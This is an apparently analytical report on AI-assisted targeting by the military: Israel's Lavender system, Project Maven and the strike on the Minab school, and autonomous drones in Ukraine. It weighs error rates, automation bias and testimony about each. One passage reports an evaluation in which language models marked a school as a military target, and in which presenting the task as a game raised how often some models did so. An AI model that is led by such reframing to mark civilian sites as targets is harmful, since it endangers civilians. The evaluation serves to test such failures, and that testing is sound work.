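The IDF told the Guardian that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether a person is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" that cross-references intelligence sources to keep information on members of armed groups up to date, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and the further restrictions in IDF directives.

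In its reply, the IDF also says that its procedures require an individual assessment of the military advantage and civilian harm expected from each strike. It says commanders make this assessment using the information available before the strike, and that it doesn't strike when the expected harm is excessive. It says it chooses munitions to suit the target and its surroundings, and that a clear majority are precision-guided. It describes unguided bombs as standard weaponry, and says its aircraft calculate where to release them for accuracy. It accuses Hamas of fighting from homes, hospitals and schools, and says it investigates exceptional incidents. It "outright rejects" the claim that it had any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. In a longer explanation published that June, the IDF (2024) objected that the press reports relied on unidentified sources.

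Both accounts describe software that combines intelligence about suspected members of armed groups, and both say that people approve the strikes. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The accounts conflict on whether the software rates individuals as likely militants, whether an analyst examined the evidence on each person, and whether anyone weighed the civilian harm case by case.

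Much of the IDF's reply describes what its rules require, while the officers describe what they say happened in the first weeks of the war. Superiors can waive rules and officers can ignore them, so the rules alone don't refute the testimony about the 20-second check.

In 2024 the IDF said it does not use AI to predict whether someone is a terrorist. That is hard to reconcile with a lecture given at Tel Aviv University in 2023 by the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre. According to +972, which obtained the footage, he described a system that found "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, and said the system had identified Hamas commanders in May 2021. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, while stressing that people make the final decisions. He may not have been describing Lavender, but the IDF's denial covers any such system. Both statements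 can be true only if the army had stopped using that system by the time of the denial.

### Software errors and human decisions

Two of the officers said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed them to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior member whom Lavender marked. B. said that the limit started at 15, fell to five and then rose again. Previously the army had allowed no civilian deaths in strikes on low-ranking members. For senior commanders, the sources said, the army approved strikes that it expected to kill more than 100 civilians.

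The New York Times separately found that officers could risk up to 20 civilian lives per strike and 500 per day, and that the military lifted the daily limit within days, according to Common Dreams' *Israel Accused of Using AI to Pick Iran Targets* (2026). The IDF denies that it assesses civilian harm by category.

If the officers are right, even perfect software would have prevented only a small share of the deaths. Suppose the army bombs 1,000 marked men at home, 100 of them wrongly marked, and each strike kills five civilian bystanders. In total, 5,100 civilians die. With perfect software, the army would bomb only the other 900 men and kill 4,500 civilians, 600 fewer. If the army kept the flawed software but refused any strike that would kill more than one bystander, at least 4,000 fewer civilians would die.

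The figure of five bystanders per strike is only an illustration. The official limits can't replace it because they show how many civilian deaths officers could accept, not how many civilians died. Rehak overlooks this distinction when he calculates that 100 junior targets would mean at least 1,500 civilian deaths. If officers could accept at most 15 deaths per strike, 1,500 is the most they could have planned for.

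The real toll could still exceed the limit when officers underestimated how many people were in a house. The sources said software estimated this number by taking the house's pre-war population and reducing it by the share of the neighbourhood's residents who had left. It would count a house with ten listed residents in a half-empty neighbourhood as holding five people. But families usually leave or stay together, so the house might be empty. It might also hold three families sheltering there. One source recalled bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding inside. Human Rights Watch (2024) likewise found that four digital tools used by the Israeli military in Gaza relied on "faulty data and inexact approximations".

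Other deaths resulted from delay. One source described a target who was at home at 8 p.m. By the time the air force bombed the building at 3 a.m., he had moved to another house with his family, and two other families with children were in the building. Lavender may have identified this man correctly. Three sources said that the army used only unguided bombs on junior targets, to save expensive ones, and that the unguided bombs could bring down a whole house.

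The decision to bomb junior members at home came first, but the army needed something like Lavender to carry it out against tens of thousands of people. People also chose to lower the threshold, which would have made the software's mistakes more common.

### Evidence since 2024

Some senior Israeli officers apparently shared the critics' doubts. The Jerusalem Post, summarising a Washington Post investigation, describes a debate at the top of the military about the quality of AI-derived intelligence and whether the AI's recommendations got enough scrutiny.

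In September 2026, Abraham and Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary in which 24 Israeli military insiders describe the targeting system. The title is a military acronym for expected civilian casualties. One participant said Lavender flagged up to 70,000 phone numbers, according to UA.News' *NAZA premieres in Venice with Israeli military testimony*. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier figure of 37,000 people, since one person can have several phones and officers kept changing the threshold. The film adds witnesses, but it isn't independent confirmation because Abraham also wrote the original investigation. The IDF rejected the film's claims, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu called for the participants to be held accountable.

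Casualty totals can't establish Lavender's error rate. The New Indian Express' *Oscar-winning Israeli filmmakers' documentary on Gaza war premieres at Venice Film Festival* puts the number of Palestinians killed in the war at more than 73,000, but that total doesn't separate fighters from civilians or show which strikes began with Lavender. United Nations figures for the first month are more useful. More than half of the dead, 6,120 people, came from 1,340 families, an average of between four and five deaths per family. This fits the officers' account of strikes on homes, although strikes on buildings proposed by Gospel could produce the same pattern.

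*Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*, a report by the Turkish state broadcaster TRT Haber, describes more serious allegations from a later +972 investigation. The broadcaster is openly hostile to Israel, so its summary needs some caution. It says that two days into the bombing, Netanyahu asked why the military had hit 1,500 targets and not 5,000. It also says that when people marked by the algorithm were killed, the army recorded all of them as "terrorists". If so, the army's count of dead militants includes people Lavender marked by mistake, and anyone who used that count to check Lavender would overestimate its accuracy.

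According to the same summary, by August 2026 the military had examined only about 150 cases from tens of thousands of strikes, and no senior officer had stood trial. An inquiry into Lavender itself would need the original sample, a record of every change to the threshold, and the intelligence on a new sample of the people the army attacked.

Private companies supply some of the military's computing. Dawn's *Israeli army utilises tech giants to store data for its incursion* reports that in July 2024 Colonel Racheli Dembinsky, who commanded the unit that oversees the army's data processing, described using Amazon's cloud and AI tools from Microsoft and Google. Her remarks don't establish that Lavender ran on any of them.

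The military has since used AI extensively in its 2026 campaign in Iran and Lebanon, according to Ynet's *Seconds that save lives*. Trita Parsi of the Quincy Institute, an American think tank, claimed that Israel bombed a Tehran park called Police Park because AI had mistaken it for a police site and nobody checked. He offered no evidence that AI chose the target, and a careless human analyst could have made the same mistake.

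## Project Maven and the school strike in Minab

Project Maven is the US military's main AI targeting programme. It finds objects in pictures and helps staff turn intelligence about places into a list of targets, whereas Lavender rates people. American forces began using Maven in December 2017. In February 2026 they used it to prepare the opening attack on Iran, which hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Officials have since blamed the school strike on old intelligence, haste and too much trust in Maven. Palantir, the American company that supplies the software, says there is no evidence that it was at fault.

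### Maven's two parts

The first part is computer vision, software that recognises objects in images. Developers train a model on large quantities of video and photographs from drones, aircraft and satellites. The military then runs the model on live feeds from a war zone to mark possible targets such as vehicles and people. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes this as a joint effort by several defence contractors, led at first by the Pentagon. Shabibi wrote the article for Airwars, which records civilian harm from military strikes.

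The second part is the Maven Smart System, Palantir's planning platform. It draws on more than 150 data inputs, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that staff can plan a strike by clicking, dragging and dropping in a single program. The platform can suggest targets, help staff rank them and work out the munitions and fuel a strike needs. It also uses large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, to scan and summarise documents.

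The two parts can fail in different ways. A vision model can mistake a farm lorry for a military one, and testers can measure how often this happens by showing it pictures whose contents they know. The platform can work as designed and still recommend bombing a school if a record it draws on lists the school as a naval base. To measure that failure, testers would have to follow real records through the platform and the staff who use it, then count how many wrong ones reached the final list.

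### Early use and early accuracy

Google, the military's first technology partner on Maven, withdrew in 2018 after protests about its involvement, and Palantir replaced it. Shabibi's account of the first deployments relies on *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Manson reports that the military introduced the vision models in December 2017 in Iraq and Syria and at Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia where US special forces were stationed.

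Developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that the country was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) quotes Manson as writing that "the operational risks of messing up weren't as high". That can only describe the risk to the military, because a Somali family living beside a wrongly chosen target was in as much danger as a family anywhere else.

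Bot Mutiny, citing The Intercept's account of Manson's book, reports that the first generation of models had a detection accuracy below 30%, and at times below 10%, in new terrain with uncertain conditions. These figures support Browne and Bailey's warning that a model trained in the desert may struggle in the jungle. They may not apply to Somalia, where the training footage came from, and they are too old to describe the models in use today.

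These accuracy figures are also hard to interpret, because "detection accuracy" can mean two things. If it means the detection rate, a model with 30% accuracy finds 30 of every 100 military vehicles and misses the other 70, which mostly means missed opportunities for the military. If it means precision, 70 of every 100 objects the model marks as military vehicles are something else, and an analyst has to catch all 70 mistakes before anyone fires. A useful figure would come with the definition of accuracy used, the terrain, the weather and the sensor. The military does not appear to have published such a figure for the models it used in 2026.

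Maven has nonetheless become a permanent part of the military. Earlier in 2026, the deputy secretary of defense wrote to Pentagon leaders that the Maven Smart System would become a program of record, which secures its use across the armed forces.

### A vehicle near Barisha

A correct detection can also lead to the deaths of the wrong people. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most American surveillance was focused on the compound. About 300 metres away, a 35-year-old farm labourer named Barakat was heading home from an olive press with two friends.

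According to Shabibi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander then called in an attack. The attack killed Barakat's friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR that the explosion blew off his right arm.

If this account is right, the model correctly recognised a vehicle on the road, and the case would count as a success in a test of detection accuracy. But recognising a vehicle doesn't establish whether the men inside are fighters, and someone had to decide that during a raid.

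The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. It opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results. Maven's role became public only through Manson's book. Bureau of AI's entry in a register of AI incidents, *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria*, classifies the evidence as press reporting only. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much the detection influenced the commander, or what else he knew about the vehicle.

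### Civilian deaths in Somalia

Maven's advocates claim it makes targeting more accurate and reduces harm to civilians. Shabibi looked for evidence of this in Airwars' records from Somalia, in an analysis that The Intercept also published as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. He compared the two years before December 2017 with the two years after, because the military rarely discloses which strikes used AI and he could not compare strikes with and without Maven.

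| Airwars' records for Somalia | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from an increase in deaths per strike.

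The share of strikes that reportedly harmed civilians rose from about 9 in 64 to at least 31 in 153. With numbers this small, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in four even if the risk per strike had not changed.

The rules for strikes changed too. The Intercept (2019) reported that President Donald Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities" in March 2017. Before then, commanders had to be nearly certain that the target was present and that the strike would not harm civilians. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also began to rely more on private contractors. These changes could have led to more strikes, and more deaths per strike, even without AI.

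The comparison is harder to interpret because the rules were loosened about nine months before Maven arrived. The "before" period therefore combines some 15 months under strict rules with nine under loose ones, while the "after" period was entirely under loose ones. A better comparison would use only the months after March 2017. Better still, researchers could compare Somalia with a country where the rules loosened at the same time but Maven arrived later.

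Maven could still have contributed to the deaths. It was meant to find more targets and speed up strikes, and more strikes followed. But the military may have used the early models for many of the 153 strikes or for hardly any. Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed, and that the Pentagon's secrecy makes it almost impossible to establish AI's role across many cases.

The same secrecy weakens the case for Maven. In reply to the investigation, a Palantir spokesperson called its technology critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The Somali figures neither refute nor support this claim, because they don't show whether even more civilians would have died without Maven. Only Palantir's customer could make that comparison.

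The military would first have to count civilian deaths properly. In February 2020, US Africa Command still maintained that more than a decade of strikes and raids in Somalia had caused only two civilian casualties, a woman and a child in April 2018, according to The Intercept (2020). But its internal documents listed seven reports of attacks in the first half of 2019 that had allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians. An evaluator who used the command's public count would have found almost no mistakes before or after Maven arrived.

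### How a school stayed on the target list

The fullest account of the Minab strike is an investigation that Bloomberg published in September 2026. More than two dozen current and former US officials spoke to Bloomberg anonymously, and some described an internal Pentagon inquiry that the government has not released. Much of what is known about the strike therefore rests on sources that outsiders can't examine.

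The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval unit of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. By 2017, walls separated it from the rest of the military compound, and it had its own entrances. A commercial satellite image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and markings for children's games. The US military's main target database still listed the site as an IRGC facility.

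In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the target database, so the note never reached the commanders. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, a summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that analysts reviewed the building several times without updating the database.

The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some of the military's target data was 10 or 20 years old. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported long-standing deficiencies in the system. The military had known about the weakness for years before it contributed to a disaster, as it had with the Patriot's identification equipment.

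In late February 2026, just after negotiations collapsed, the Trump administration ordered an air assault on Iran. Staff had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets, according to The New Indian Express. They entered the Minab site into Maven with its old label, and it was among the targets recommended for the first day. Preparing a proposed target list could take staff hours in previous conflicts, but with Maven they did much of this work in minutes, according to Zee News.

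Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders then reviewed the target, and they reportedly remained highly confident throughout that it was military. But several reviews are much safer than one only if the reviewers can make different mistakes. Suppose each of five reviewers would miss a wrong label 20% of the time. If they worked from independent evidence, all five would miss it only about once in 3,000 cases. If they relied on the same label and the same outdated image, an error that misled one would probably mislead the rest, and the chance of all five missing it would stay close to 20%.

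According to NDTV, the New York Times reported in June that the officials choosing targets had used seven-year-old satellite pictures that showed no school. But pictures that old would date from about 2019, when the walls had been up for around two years and a commercial satellite had already photographed the pitch. Either the pictures were older or less detailed than reported, or they showed signs of a school that the reviewers did not recognise.

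Two further checks could have caught the mistake. The Pentagon has specialists who map civilian life around a target and suggest less dangerous ways to attack it. None of them reviewed the target in Minab, and the rules did not require them to. Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the attack, had only one of these specialists left after staff cuts.

The other check is an optional process called target vetting, which tests the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. It remains unclear whether CENTCOM did the vetting.

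On 28 February two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school compound. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If the school had been the only mistake among 1,000 targets, the list would have been 99.9% correct. That error rate produces one such mistake every day at 1,000 targets a day, but only one about every 20 days at 50 a day, which would give the military some chance to investigate and recheck the remaining targets. Nobody outside the military can say how many of the other targets were wrong too.

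Estimates of the number killed differ. Iranian authorities reported 175 dead, including 168 schoolgirls, and 95 injured, according to Fakti.bg's *US used AI in Minab school strike that killed 175*. A United Nations mission put the death toll at 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Amnesty International reported 156 deaths, 120 of them children, but Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială ar putea încurca civilii cu țintele militare* notes that Amnesty relied on Iranian data that nobody could independently verify. NDTV's account of the Bloomberg investigation reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. The close match between the UN and Amnesty totals is weak confirmation if both relied on Iranian records.

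### People, software or both

In March, less than three weeks after the strike, former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign told Albergotti that humans were to blame. They said the compound was a deliberate target, one analysts had selected in advance, and was probably on a list the military had compiled over decades. The military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti added that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because a closer look at the imagery or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. Reuters had found the school by scanning Iranian business listings.

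Later reports support the first part of this explanation, that the wrong label came from people and badly connected databases long before anyone fed it into Maven. The claim that AI would probably have caught the error is weaker, because an internet search can prevent a strike on a school only if someone has told the software to look for evidence that each target is wrong.

A test from November 2026 suggests that newer AI might also have failed to recognize the school. Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, asked models to mark military targets on public satellite photographs of the site from 2024 and 2025, in which a wall separated the school from the compound. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69% of trials (22 of 32), more often than any other model, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*.

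Știrile ProTV reports that OpenAI's models never marked the school when Vals asked about ordinary satellite images. When the researchers presented the task as a game, three of the models marked it in 28%, 41% and 34% of trials. Even the perfect scores offer little reassurance. If each model had 32 attempts, as the percentages suggest, a run without errors shows only that its error rate was below about 9%, by a common rule of thumb.

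The scenario was simplified, and some prompts asked for three targets, which may have pushed models to mark doubtful ones. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* reports that Anthropic called the results unacceptable but said the test measured image recognition, not Claude's competence or involvement in any real operation. The test does not establish that Claude chose the school in February. Accounts of Claude's role in Maven differ. The Decoder cites earlier reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, whereas Albergotti describes it as a tool for summarising documents.

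The officials who spoke to Bloomberg put more weight on how staff used the software. They said some people at CENTCOM relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. If the officials are right, these staff showed the kind of automation bias that causes errors of omission, because they took the lack of a warning as a sign that the record was sound.

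Reviewers may also have relied on software to find problems that it would check for only at their request. Albergotti's sources said that human reviewers would normally look over the targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike and, if they noticed an anomaly, ask for computer vision to compare old and new satellite images. That comparison might have revealed the walls, but a reviewer would ask for it only after becoming suspicious. A reviewer who expected Maven to raise any problems would have had less reason to look for them.

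It is harder to tell how much Maven's speed mattered. The work it shortened included assembling target lists and checking whether each target suited the operation's aims. Neither task requires anyone to check whether a site listed as a naval base is still one, and analysts with far more time had failed to correct the entry in earlier years. But someone who spends hours on a list may look up a site out of curiosity, and in this case a brief search could have revealed the error.

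The planners also chose their deadline. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets is different from responding to an attack, especially when a country has chosen to launch the operation. Unlike the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, CENTCOM was not reacting to an apparent incoming missile and could have spent another day on its target list.

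Palantir says it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts told Bloomberg that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the information it feeds into Maven, and that users often come to understand such tools differently from what the contract specifies. Palantir may therefore be right about both its contract and its code, but the officials' complaint is about what staff believed the product would do. Browne and Bailey's test of human readiness covers this, and someone should have applied it before the war.

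Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that there was no excuse for a command failing to verify its intelligence. He said targeting had become a moribund profession during two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs. If he is right, the military adopted software that produces targets faster while it was running short of people who knew how to check them.

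The explanations are compatible. The database error came first, and without it the school would probably not have been on the list. Maven seems to have passed the error along quickly and given some staff a reason not to check for it. Nobody appears to have measured how often Maven and its users together missed wrong records, so the combination was not ready for this job even if the software worked as designed. Maven's logs could help settle how much the software was at fault by showing whether it ranked the school highly through its own analysis or only displayed a target that planners had already chosen.

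### The UN finding and the American response

Shortly before Bloomberg's report, a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, both in Minab and in a second strike the same day. Hindustan Times reports that the second strike scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and homes in Lamerd and killed 22 people.

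The mission said that the United States had not taken every feasible step before the Minab strike to confirm that it was attacking a military site, and that this "went beyond negligence". The report is not binding, and its standard of proof, reasonable grounds, is lower than a criminal court's. The finding doesn't depend on settling what Maven did, because the attacker had a duty to check the target whatever software its staff had used.

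The Trump administration first blamed Iran for the strike, but weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk missile, which Iran does not have. On 19 May CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said preliminary findings had "correlated" the strike with US forces. In June Trump said that nobody had deliberately targeted the school. That may well be true, but it does not address the charge that nobody checked properly. In July he told Fox News that he didn't think anyone would ever be able to say what had happened.

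Zee News reported that White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly dismissed the UN report, saying the Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

More than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to the defence secretary in March to ask whether Maven had helped identify the school as a target. The Pentagon declined to answer publicly while its inquiry continued. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the inquiry had been effectively complete for several months, but in November the Pentagon still described it as under way.

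### Checks added to Maven

After the strike, Palantir gave Maven new functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for reasons to disqualify it and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the new functions had already found some anomalies. The change suggests that the check was technically possible, though it doesn't prove that the earlier version was defective. Targeting experts have also suggested automatically comparing each target with public services such as Google Maps.

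The base-rate problem is less serious for a check like this, because a flag leads to a second look rather than a strike. Suppose a list of 1,000 targets includes 10 with outdated records. If the check catches 8 of the 10 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990, only 14% of its roughly 58 flags are correct. Analysts would spend some time checking the 50 or so false alarms, but each correct flag could save a building full of people.

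The danger would lie in the roughly 940 unflagged targets. Two would still have outdated records, and staff might trust them more because the software had checked them. The software's real detection rate matters a great deal, and the phrase "some anomalies" does not specify it. Before relying on the new functions, the military could add old entries with known errors to a practice list and count how many get past both the software and the reviewers.

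Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that critics gave this warning at a hearing in Washington in September. On 23 October, the retired general David Petraeus said he believed that a human had made the final decision to strike Minab. This fits the other accounts but is not very reassuring, because the people who approved the target apparently believed the same wrong label.

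International rules on autonomous weapons may not cover systems like Maven. In November, governments at a UN weapons conference were considering whether to start negotiating a treaty. According to Bot Mutiny, the definition under discussion includes only systems that both select and strike a target, so it would exclude a platform that recommends targets and leaves the attack to people.

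## Autonomous drones in Ukraine and in American trials

Lavender and Maven propose targets, and people carry out the attacks. In the war between Russia and Ukraine, drones increasingly finish attacks on their own because jamming cuts their link to the pilot before they reach the target. Nearly all of them still seem to strike targets that a person picked. But in July 2026, a Russian drone that had apparently picked its own target killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine.

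### What a drone can do without its pilot

People call a drone autonomous if it can do any of three different things. One is to navigate without a signal. The drone's computer works out its position by comparing camera images with stored satellite images, so it doesn't need GPS. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar for the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Ukraine's long-range drones usually follow more than 1,000 waypoints to avoid Russian air defences.

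Another is target lock, or last-mile guidance. Many front-line attack drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers by watching live video. With target lock, the pilot finds a truck on the screen and flips a switch, and the software tracks the truck and flies the drone into it. A Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, makes a target-lock module that costs about $50 to $100.

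The third is to choose a target. Operators send the drone to an area, and it attacks whatever resembles a category its software has learned to recognise. Only a drone used this way is an autonomous weapon. If the software chooses wrongly, the drone may hit someone nobody had decided to attack, whereas a failed target lock will probably make it miss what the pilot chose.

Jamming drives the demand for all three. A jammer transmits a strong signal that drowns out the drone's radio link or its GPS. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach 200 to 300 metres. A drone flying at 100 km/h needs about nine seconds to cross 250 metres, and without target lock nobody is steering it during that time. If the pilot locks on from a kilometre away, the jammer has little effect.

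Target lock also helps when hills or buildings block the radio signal, and when the video reaches the pilot two or three seconds late. In that time, a truck at 60 km/h moves 33 to 50 metres. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a Ukrainian pilot called Mex recalls a strike 20 kilometres away on what appeared to be a tank. He says his team could not have hit it without the extra guidance.

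### What the two sides were using in 2026

Of the nearly 2 million drones that Kyiv put on contract in 2024, only 10,000, about half of one percent, definitely had machine guidance, according to Breaking Defense (2025). Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* reports that both sides now use target lock routinely. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, but without a starting number, the increase doesn't show how many strikes there were.

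*Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites one unnamed defence source, who said that Ukraine had used over 10,000 Hornets in three months and that most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting. The Hornet is an American-designed attack drone with a range of more than 200 km. A Russian security source told the news agency Tass that most Ukrainian drones striking Russia fly pre-programmed routes by themselves, so the two sides roughly agree about navigation.

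There is much less evidence that drones choose their own targets. The Hornet's software can reportedly detect, track and attack a target alone, but this doesn't show that crews let it choose its targets. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator and now an analyst for a Ukrainian drone regiment, describes the Hornet's target lock as a way to finish an attack when the satellite link drops. He says people are still largely in control of every system on the battlefield, according to UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*. KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026) likewise calls AI "still mainly human-in-the-loop".

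Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister until recently, has described exceptions. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that he said Ukraine recently tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. He also said that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. Yet Bondar's study found in March 2025 that autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield". Either her interviewees didn't know about those strikes, or Fedorov was counting drones that finished an attack on a target a pilot had chosen.

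### Hit rates without a trial

Nobody appears to have published a controlled trial of machine guidance in this war. The figures usually cited come from Bondar's interviews and from a *Forbes* report summarised by Euromaidan Press.

| What the figure describes | Success rate | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Most missions with small, cheap FPV drones | 10–15% | Front-line operators, to CSIS |
| Missions by highly skilled pilots | 30–50% | Front-line operators, to CSIS |
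| Strikes without autonomous navigation | 10–20% | Military and company interviewees, to CSIS |
| Strikes with autonomous navigation | 70–80% | Military and company interviewees, to CSIS |
| Strikes by AI-equipped drones | 80% | Developers, relayed by Euromaidan Press |

Bondar concludes that guidance makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed. That is right if 20% of unaided strikes succeed, but if only 10% do, the improvement is seven- or eightfold. She notes that interviewees from several organisations agreed on the figures. Their agreement supports the figures only if they kept separate counts, and some of them work for companies that may sell the technology.

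A commander in Ukraine's National Guard, whom Forbes calls Michael, doubts that the software beats a good pilot. He says a skilled pilot with good equipment can also reach 80%. His unit's own tests of target lock were "quite inconclusive", because the target had to stand out clearly from the background.

The figures may also count different things. Suppose 100 guided drones take off, 40 get close enough to lock on, and 30 of those hit. A manufacturer counting lock-ons could correctly report a 75% success rate, and a commander counting launches could correctly report 30%. A fair trial would randomly assign guided and unguided drones to the same pilots and count every launch. It is still plausible that guidance raises the hit rate, since a drone that keeps steering after it loses its pilot's signal should hit more often than one that doesn't. Bondar reports that guided drones often need only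 one or two attempts per target, compared with eight or nine without guidance.

None of these figures shows how often a drone hits the wrong target. In the defence ministry's September tests, each drone had to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. The tests measured whether a drone could hit a military vehicle, but not whether it would avoid a civilian one, such as a bus.

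### Why some makers leave the choice to a person

Ihor Matviyuk, director of Aero Center, a Ukrainian company that builds and deploys semi-autonomous drones, told Military Times that automatic targeting finds "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged. This is one developer's estimate, but he has a commercial reason to give a higher one. It is consistent with Pentagon data in which Maven identified objects with about 60% accuracy, compared with 84% for human analysts.

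A missed tank doesn't endanger bystanders, but they would be in danger if developers responded by letting the software attack on weaker resemblances, as the Israeli officers reportedly did when they lowered Lavender's threshold. Developers also can't rely on the software's own confidence to prevent mistaken attacks. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting system was right about 25% of the time in real conditions while reporting 90% confidence. Major General Daniel Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

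Enemies also try to deceive the software. Bondar writes that AI can see through decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, while Breaking Defense reports that machine vision has proved even easier to deceive than people. These claims could both be true if they concern different decoys. Bondar says developers have to keep retraining their models as the enemy adapts, so a measured error rate may be wrong within months.

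The harm from recognition errors depends on where the drone is searching. Suppose the software spots half of all military vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of civilian ones. Near the trenches, where perhaps 90 of every 100 vehicles are military, fewer than 1% of its flags would be civilian. On a road far behind the front, where 50 of 1,000 vehicles are military, it would flag 25 military vehicles and 19 civilian ones. A drone that works well at the front could therefore be dangerous to civilians at the end of a 200-kilometre flight.

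Matviyuk's company leaves the final strike decision to an operator "to prevent civilians from getting under the blow", and every other Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times said it also leaves that decision to a person. Matviyuk still wants operators to do less of the work, and he thinks automatic targeting suits large offensives against targets that aren't camouflaged.

An operator's approval also offers limited protection, because nobody can call the drone off once the link is lost. At 100 km/h, a drone that locks on from a kilometre away flies for about 36 seconds before it hits, long enough for a civilian to walk up to a targeted truck.

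### Zaporizhzhia and the missing casualty figures

On 6 July 2026 about six small Russian drones flew into Zaporizhzhia without transmitting any radio signals. Operators had launched them towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front. Kramer (2026) reports in The New York Times that one crashed into a wall on its way to the station and exploded. The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48.

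According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, the software had learned to recognise propane tanks and selected a target during the last part of the flight. The drones had no antennas for remote control. Investigators found an unencrypted computer module containing images of the terrain and code that listed the categories of object to attack. Nvidia, the American chipmaker, confirmed from photographs that the hardware was its Jetson Orin, a small computer sold to students and start-ups. Most of this evidence comes from Ukrainian officials, who are a party to the war, but it includes code from the weapon itself, which is better evidence than outsiders have about Lavender.

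Bondar called these the first documented civilian deaths caused by a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting, but the drone's choice of target doesn't seem to have caused them. People had sent it to a petrol station in a city, and it failed to clear an apartment building, which is a navigation failure. Better recognition of propane tanks would not have saved the three victims. If the drone had flown over the building and hit the tanks, it might have killed more people.

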